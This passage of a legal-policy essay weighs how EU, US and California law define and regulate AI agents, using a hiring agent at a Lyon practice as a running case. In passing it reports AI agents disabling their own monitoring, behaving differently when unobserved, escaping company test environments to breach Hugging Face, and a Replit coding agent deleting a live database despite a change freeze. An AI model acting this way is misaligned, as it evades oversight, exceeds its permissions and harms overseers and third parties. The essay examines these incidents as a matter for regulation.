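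The two proposed fixes do not depend on that theory, and they would help with agents:

1. **Providers should state the intended purpose precisely enough to test.** "Supports recruitment" can't be tested. "Ranks applicants for junior architect posts from CVs in French" can.
2. **Providers should report performance in a standard, auditable form**, so that anyone can compare a system with its earlier self and with other customers' copies.

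The comparison between copies matters because, as Ferrario points out, the Act has no criterion of its own for when two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. The hospital's provider had sold licences to twelve institutions, and evidence from one may not hold for the others. Copies of an agent that keeps its own notes would start to differ within days.

### The customer who turns into a provider

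Under the Act, a provider is supposed to design a system and a deployer to use it as instructed. The Lyon practice also decides which mailboxes the agent can read, whether the agent asks before sending anything, and what job it has. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the deployer's only duties relevant to performance are logging and monitoring, even though the deployer may have the greatest ability to control an agent in use.

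Under the Act, a customer or anyone else who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. In January 2028 the practice would therefore need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for an agent it did not build and a model whose training it knows nothing about.

The Omnibus now requires the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider need not do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the seller's agent out of the high-risk category therefore probably also frees the seller from helping. The practice would then have all the duties and no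 right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is the worst fit between the Act and general agents, because their sellers have a strong reason to write such an exclusion.

It is also unclear whether typing a request "modifies the intended purpose". A partner who once asks the agent to compare two CVs has arguably only misused it, in which case nobody owes the high-risk duties for that comparison. Using the agent regularly for the firm's recruitment looks much more like a change of purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the chain of suppliers, which may settle when a new use counts as a change of purpose.

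### Human oversight of 172 rejections

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. The measures must match each system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Unlike the definition in Article 3(1), Article 14 treats more autonomy as a reason for more care.

Suppose the practice gets 180 applications for one post. The agent reads them in ten minutes and proposes 8 people. A partner studies those 8 carefully and replaces one of them. The partner could also reverse any of the 172 rejections, but has no particular reason to open those files. As with the refund agent under Kazakhstan's autonomy classes, someone has the power to cancel a decision but doesn't use it. Reading all 172 at three minutes each would take more than eight and a half hours, which is the work the agent was supposed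 to save.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the oversight rules seem ill-suited to systems that people intend to run largely independently. They are right if oversight means approving each step, but Article 14 does not clearly require that. The partner could instead read 20 randomly chosen rejected applications in an hour. If the faulty script had wrongly marked down a tenth of the rejected applicants, the sample would have an almost 90% chance of including at least one of those applicants. It would do little to help a single person whom the agent misjudged for some other reason.

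Sampling doesn't help if the agent interferes with its supervision. Article 14 assumes that a system stays within the controls people have built, but in October 2026 two of OpenAI's agents disabled their own monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected to be watched and behaved differently when they didn't.

The performance rules have similar problems. Providers must declare how accurate a high-risk system is, which presupposes a right answer, but there is no single correct shortlist of 8 people out of 180. Robustness, meaning resilience to errors and changing conditions, suits agents better, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act mostly has technical faults in mind, to be handled with backups and fail-safes. Their main example of failure without a broken component comes from a small vending machine that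 Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

The paper therefore concludes that rules about a finished product will miss risks that arise in use, that disclosure by providers can't make up for responsibility scattered among several companies, and that regulators lack tools to oversee agents continuously and intervene when necessary. Continuous oversight makes sense for an agent that runs a power grid. For a shortlisting tool in a small office, it would probably cost more than it was worth, and Ferrario's standard reports would be a cheaper start.

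### The same agent in Denver

Colorado's act on automated decision-making, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, avoids several of these problems because a company's duties depend on what a tool contributes to a decision. If the practice were in Denver, the agent could sort e-mail, answer clients, book interviews and probably summarise CVs without triggering any duties under the act. If the agent scored applicants, the practice would owe them the same notice, explanation and offer of human review as the company with the call centres.

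The seller's intentions and the notes the agent wrote last week make little difference for the practice, which remains a deployer and never takes on the maker's duties. Its obligations would be much lighter than in Lyon but would start eleven months earlier. However, this simpler act would not apply if the agent sent one client's confidential drawings to another.

### The second route, through the model

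Everything so far concerns the system. The EU puts a separate set of duties on the company that makes the general-purpose model inside it, if the model poses *systemic risk*. Roughly, this means that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. There are two ways for a model to enter the category:

- **By training compute.** The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks but, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, may argue that its model is an exception.
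- **By designation.** The Commission can designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as its size, its training data and its reach in the EU market. Point (e) covers capabilities, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to.

The European Commission tells companies that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Designation can therefore depend on how autonomous a model is, whereas Article 3(1) only requires some autonomy. The reference to tool use is slightly odd, because a model has no tools until other software connects it to some, and one company may give it a terminal while another gives it nothing. It makes more sense to ask how well the model uses tools when it has them. The criterion will probably matter most for models trained with less computing power that turn out to be very good agents, since the leading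 models are likely to exceed the compute threshold anyway.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and providers that follow it are presumed to comply. Under the code, providers test a model as part of an agent with tools, and consider whether it learns while in use or colludes with other AI systems. They must always assess the risk of losing control over the model. Gardhouse and colleagues regard this as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly. They doubt that it works as well against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy as against a model that takes one harmful action on request.

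These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. If the model inside the Lyon agent is in the category, its maker already has these duties while the agent is only sorting e-mail. But they won't help the applicants much, because the maker doesn't know that the practice is hiring, and an unfair shortlist at one firm is not a systemic risk.

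### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The dispute over the agents that broke out of company tests in 2026 is also about the model duties. Article 2 of the Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and let companies experiment before selling anything.

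Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and called it a stretch to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both statements, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

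The comparison is intuitive but hard to find in the Act's text. Placing a system on the market and putting it into service both involve somebody supplying it, and nobody supplies an escaped agent. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial for the system's intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A company could also cite the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers in which officials say the Act does not cover research and prototyping before release.

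The Commission has better arguments than the virus comparison. The first is that a company can put a model into service by using it internally. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) makes this case, with an exception for models built and used only for scientific research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the same question about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in it. The law firm Weil is more cautious, advising in *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* that models used only internally are generally out of scope. But this holds only if the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights, and copying private data from another company's servers arguably does affect them.

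The second argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The third depends on whether either model was already on sale in the EU. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke out was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale there, an exemption for testing before release would not cover it. The other, a research model, is a harder case, so the answer could differ between two models in the same attack.

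The Commission has not yet publicly chosen among these arguments. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment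 during internal research, which is close to the argument from Article 55.

If the Commission finds against either company, it could fine that company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its other strong powers are to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and these do little about a model that was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have shut a model down and are using another. Pandit would rather have regulators clarify which precautions they can demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its maker has fixed the safety problem.

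## Would a different kind of definition work better?

Existing definitions cover most AI agents, so the case for replacing them depends on whether another definition would carry more suitable duties. The one systematic attempt to grade definitions asked a narrower question. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tested whether a definition separates AI from everything else. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation", and a definition has to meet six conditions:

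- it favours no particular technique;
- it is technically unambiguous;
- it uses objective terms;
- it excludes work from other fields, such as mathematics and statistics;
- it excludes computing that is not AI;
- it includes every AI technique.

For the last three conditions, the researchers compared each definition with examples they had already sorted into AI, other computing and non-computing. They then labelled each definition appropriate for regulation, in need of revision, or a concrete risk.

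They graded the definitions in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, Brazil's bill as introduced in 2023, a UK bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond, and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act bill of 2023. They found none of them appropriate, and all four had the more serious fault of covering work that has nothing to do with AI. The UK bill relied on "cognitive abilities", which they thought too subjective, and the US bill excluded only one kind of non-AI computing, "passive computing infrastructure". They added that later revisions in the EU and Brazil had reduced the risk.

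The study dates from January 2024, before companies widely sold today's kind of AI agent. Its examples come from lists of computing fields and techniques, and adding agents would probably change few of the grades. An agent and a spam filter are both AI, so a definition gets full marks for including both, even if the law then treats them identically. VADER also counts breadth as a fault regardless of what duties the law imposes. The US bill deliberately covers ordinary software because its sponsors cared about decisions rather than techniques.

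### Defining agents separately

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would let people use software to shop, post and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers in any month of the past year.

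This definition leaves out autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives and inference. It does not require AI, so a script that reorders cat food every month could qualify. The definition identifies an agent by its permission, and the agent's duties concern how it uses that permission. The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, take the care an ordinarily prudent person would take, and keep real-time records. It must not hand its authority to another company's AI system unless the user specifically agrees. The draft places these duties on the software, which can't pay a fine, but it also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent complies.

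Permission is a good basis for such duties because it is what agents most often get wrong. If Ms Lin's assistant paid 2,080 yuan when her limit was 2,000, it would breach the duty to follow her directions, and lawyers would not need to decide how autonomous it was. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, suggests that independent agents could also help competition by acting as a counterweight to the platforms, since they can find the best deals and get past manipulative design.

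The definition's main weakness is that it covers only agents that somebody authorised to use a large platform. No user had sent the July agents to Hugging Face, so they would fall outside it. Even for authorised agents, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that the bill as introduced does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The law firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

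*AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) also gives the public a general description of an agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions "with minimal human oversight in service of a defined goal". The draft bill leaves this out of its definitions, which is probably fortunate. An agent that asks before every action has more than minimal oversight, and "a defined goal" raises the same doubts about reward-seeking as "human-defined objectives".

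The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would leave the details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would have a year to write standards. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would cover how organisations list every agent on their systems, verify who built it, detect when it goes beyond its approved limits, and revoke its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

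This approach works even for agents whose maker is unknown or that several companies built, because the network's owner does the work. But the list needs a rule for what counts as one agent. If an invoice agent creates twelve helpers that each run for two minutes, the list could have one new entry or thirteen. NIST would have to solve the counting problem that Arbel and colleagues describe, and software would have to be able to apply the solution continuously.

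California came closest to a general definition. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have been the first law, state or federal, to define agentic AI, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supported it with reservations. The June version covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output is partly random, that could do all of the following:

1. work towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them;
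2. carry out actions, such as running code outside the system, using tools or making purchases;
3. get out of its own or its user's network or command shell.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026) called this definition "neither simple nor broad". The Center objected that some agents are not stochastic, that officials would have to prove how random a system was before they could regulate it, and that the definition requires all three abilities. The requirement about leaving the network has another problem, because a company that tests an agent in a sealed environment would sincerely believe that the agent can't get out, and would learn that it had an agentic system only after an escape.

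The Center's proposal has a gap too, because it requires "multiple coordinated AI agents", which excludes an agent working alone. This requirement follows a distinction in a February 2026 OECD research paper, which the committee quotes. The OECD uses "AI agent" for a single system that acts with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over a long time. The committee's staff instead suggested a system of "one or more agents", which covers a single agent but doesn't define "agent".

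In July the Assembly substituted Cabaldon's new wording. It covers an AI system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by breaking them into tasks, can adjust its behaviour to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and can act in the world. One example of acting, "operating outside its own", seems to be missing a noun. The text excludes systems that only respond to direct prompts and also lack access to a network or command shell. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) lists the bill's last action as 13 August, when the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it, effectively ending its chances for that session.

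American law already had a definition of a software agent, though few people discussing AI mention it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can make a binding contract even if no person knew of it. The official commentary assumed that these programs would stay within preset instructions. It also said that AI might one day let them act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

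The table below applies these definitions to the four cases, with "clear", "arguable" and "doubtful" used as before.

| Definition | 1. Agent that keeps notes | 2. Agent that seeks reward | 3. The July group as one system | 4. Agent with loosened controls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner draft, custodial user agent | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful | a user must have sent it to a large platform |
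| Warner's public description | clear | arguable | doubtful | clear | it needs a defined goal and minimal oversight |
| SB 1106, June | doubtful | arguable | arguable | clear | it must be able to leave its network |
| SB 1106, July | clear | clear | arguable | clear | it fits any system that plans, adjusts and acts |
| Electronic agent, 1999 | clear | clear | arguable | clear | it needs only automatic action without review |

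The 1999 definition does as well as the best of the newer ones, mostly because it is so broad that it would cover a thermostat. Cabaldon's July text excludes thermostats and handles the cases well, so it is the best of the five as a description of agents. But EU law covers the same agents without a separate category. The stronger argument for a separate definition is that lawmakers could use it to impose duties on agents, such as limits on spending or records of every action, without imposing them on spam filters. The committee's strongest argument for caution is that definitions spread from one law to others. California's general definition of AI appeared in thirteen sections of the state's codes within eighteen months of taking effect, so a definition that misses some agents could soon leave the same gap in many laws.

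### Defining the decision

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2019, defines the software it covers by how that software is used. An *automated decision system* is a computational process that makes, or helps a person make, a decision that affects consumers. The definition mentions machine learning only as an example. The 2022 version covers almost any software whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", but its main duties apply only to critical decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Congress has passed neither version.

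The best evidence for this approach is that the act's wording needed no update after ChatGPT arrived in 2022, while the OECD and others had to revise definitions based on capabilities, as Cavello and colleagues note. The wording would not need updating for agents that choose applicants either, since a rejected applicant is in the same position whether a formula, a neural network or a team of agents produced the result.

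California has enacted a definition of this kind. Its 2023 law on an inventory of the state's own software defines an automated decision system as a process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score, that assists or replaces a person's discretionary decision and materially affects people. Because the definition names statistical modelling, it plainly covers a benefits office's logistic regression, which resolves the dispute over regression that the European Commission left open. The inventory lists only *high-risk* systems, meaning those used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

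The approach fails when an agent does harm without making a listed decision. The California committee cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Jason Lemkin, the technology entrepreneur trying it out, had imposed a freeze on changes. The agent had not scored anyone or decided an application, so a law about consequential decisions would have required no notice, assessment or human review beforehand, and Lemkin would have had to rely on his contract with Replit. California's legislators evidently saw the gap, because the July version of SB 1106 would have added agentic AI to the state inventory alongside automated decision systems.

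One repair would be to add consequential *actions* to the list, such as deleting records, paying money, publishing private data or switching off a safety control. But ordinary software routinely does such things. A bank's standing orders pay money every night, and a backup program deletes old files. To exclude these programs, a drafter would need a further test, perhaps whether a person had specified the particular action in advance. That is very close to asking how autonomous the system is, which decision-based definitions avoid.

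### Counting computation and revenue

Some laws define the model by the amount of computation used to train it, or define the developer by its size. These are the main thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines of 2025 | more than 10²³ calculations, and the model can generate language, images or video | whether a model is probably general-purpose |
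| EU, AI Act | more than 10²⁵ calculations | whether the law presumes systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ calculations | whether it is a frontier model |
| California, SB 53 | more than $500 million in yearly revenue | whether its developer is a large one with extra duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | whether its developer is a large frontier developer |
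| US House, draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | more than $500 million in revenue | whether a frontier developer must publish its risk assessments |

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the amendments to that state's law on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) explains that they made the changes the governor's office had asked for when the original became law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the federal draft in June. It would also require large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to check their compliance, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

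A rough formula shows what the computing thresholds mean. Training takes about six calculations for each of the model's weights, for each *token*, or piece of text, that it reads. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

calculations, which is the EU's line for systemic risk. California's line is ten times higher. The formula leaves out later reinforcement learning, though SB 53 counts it.

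The advantage of such a threshold is certainty. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to decide what "infers" means or who set an agent's goals. All the July agents that ran on one large model would be covered through that model, whether they count as one system or 1,200. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so it covers agents that were never put on sale. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such agents.

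But a regulator can learn very little from the number about how an agent behaves. In Case 1, an agent's notes improved its results without any more training computation. In Case 2, an early and a late version of o3 behaved very differently, and if both were above the line, the law would treat them alike. The threshold also leaves out the company that connects a model to its payment system and turns off approvals, because that company trained nothing. For harms like Lemkin's lost database, the deploying company's choices matter at least as much as the model.

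Revenue is an even weaker measure of risk, because it mainly shows which companies can afford to comply. Suppose one company earns $600 million a year and another earns $400 million, and each trains an equally capable model above California's threshold. Both must report serious safety incidents, but only the larger company has to publish and follow a full safety framework. That is a reasonable way to protect small companies. Revenue works better for limiting a company's duties than for deciding whether the law applies to it at all.

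Axios reports that a July bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would judge models directly, letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it deems too dangerous. The department could respond to what a model has done, but a developer could not work out in advance whether it would use this power.

### Keeping a broad definition and updating it

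California's committee recommends simple, broad definitions that describe what a system does instead of how it works. It argues that a legislature can easily narrow a broad term for a particular law, for example by defining a "covered AI system", but that widening a narrow term after new products appear is harder. The 2024 Colorado act uses the same approach, with narrower terms nested inside a broad one. A legislature, court or agency still has to revise the narrower terms.

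Legislatures are slow and tend to copy old text. The Mississippi Legislature sent its governor *House Bill 1723* (2026), whose stated purpose is to define AI. The bill repeats the 2020 federal wording, including "human-defined objectives", more than two years after the OECD removed that phrase.

Agencies could respond faster. If officials had to decide whether a bank agent that writes its own notes is adaptive, an agency could publish an answer within months. Kazakhstan's ministry already has the power to set criteria for what counts as an AI system. Utah has a smaller version of this approach. Under Utah Legislature's *HB0320* (2026), in force since May, a company can make a "joint interpretation agreement" with the state's AI office and a relevant agency to clarify how a state law applies to its technology. This works well for unusual products, but a competitor with a similar product can't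 safely rely on an agreement it isn't party to.

In the United States the main objection is constitutional. Nicholas Garcia, an editor of Cavello and colleagues' handbook, argues that Congress can no longer leave agencies to update technical terms, as it used to. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Garcia is right that an agency can no longer expect to win an argument over what "infers" means just because its reading is reasonable. But his conclusion goes too far, because the Court also recognised that a statute can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, within limits. Congress could therefore write that AI "has the meaning that NIST sets by rule", provided it gave NIST some principle to follow.

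Brazil's proposed "living law" raises a harder objection, that regulators would decide who has to obey the law. There are ways to limit this power. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold, but not the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and the Parliament and Council can block the change. California's SB 53 is more cautious, requiring the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and developer every year but allowing it only to recommend changes to the legislature. The EU's arrangement is probably better for a number that becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, and California's for definitions that penalties depend on.

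### Doing without a definition

The handbook's introduction starts from the premise that there is no single correct definition, and its last chapter, by Garcia, is called "When Not to Define AI". Lawmakers can often leave the term out. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938, and it covers companies' lies about chatbots as well as their lies about other products. Texas used the same kind of law against Pieces Technologies without having to prove that the company's product was AI.

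Some laws that define AI would work without the definition. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used AI has been unable to argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute relies on the state's general definition of AI, so the parties could in theory argue for months about whether the product infers anything. The legislature could have avoided that dispute by writing "software" instead, and the rule would still make sense, because nobody should escape liability by blaming an ordinary program either.

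A law that doesn't mention AI can still make assumptions about who acts. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". It needs no definition of AI, and breaking into Hugging Face is the sort of conduct it was written for. But agents broke in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The Act's drafters in the 1980s assumed that a person would be behind every break-in. A civil claim for negligence would fit better, because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care in running its test, which a court can decide without classifying the agents or determining their goals.

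The strongest argument against having no definition is that a negligence claim comes after the harm. Duties to test, register, keep logs or warn people apply beforehand, so a company has to know whether it has them. A hospital, for example, needs a rule about what to check before it gives an agent access to its patient records. That rule could cover any software that can change a record without a person's approval, and the hospital could apply it without knowing whether the software is AI.

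California's legislature seems to be moving towards rules for particular uses. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, reported on 1 September that lawmakers had approved more than twenty bills that restrict AI by sector instead of regulating it broadly. The bills aim to keep people legally responsible for consequential decisions and to protect children, employees and patients. A rule for hospitals can name the records and staff it covers, so its definition of AI matters much less. The drawback is that an agent with no fixed job, like the one in the Lyon architecture practice, moves from one sector's rules to another's whenever somebody gives it a new task.
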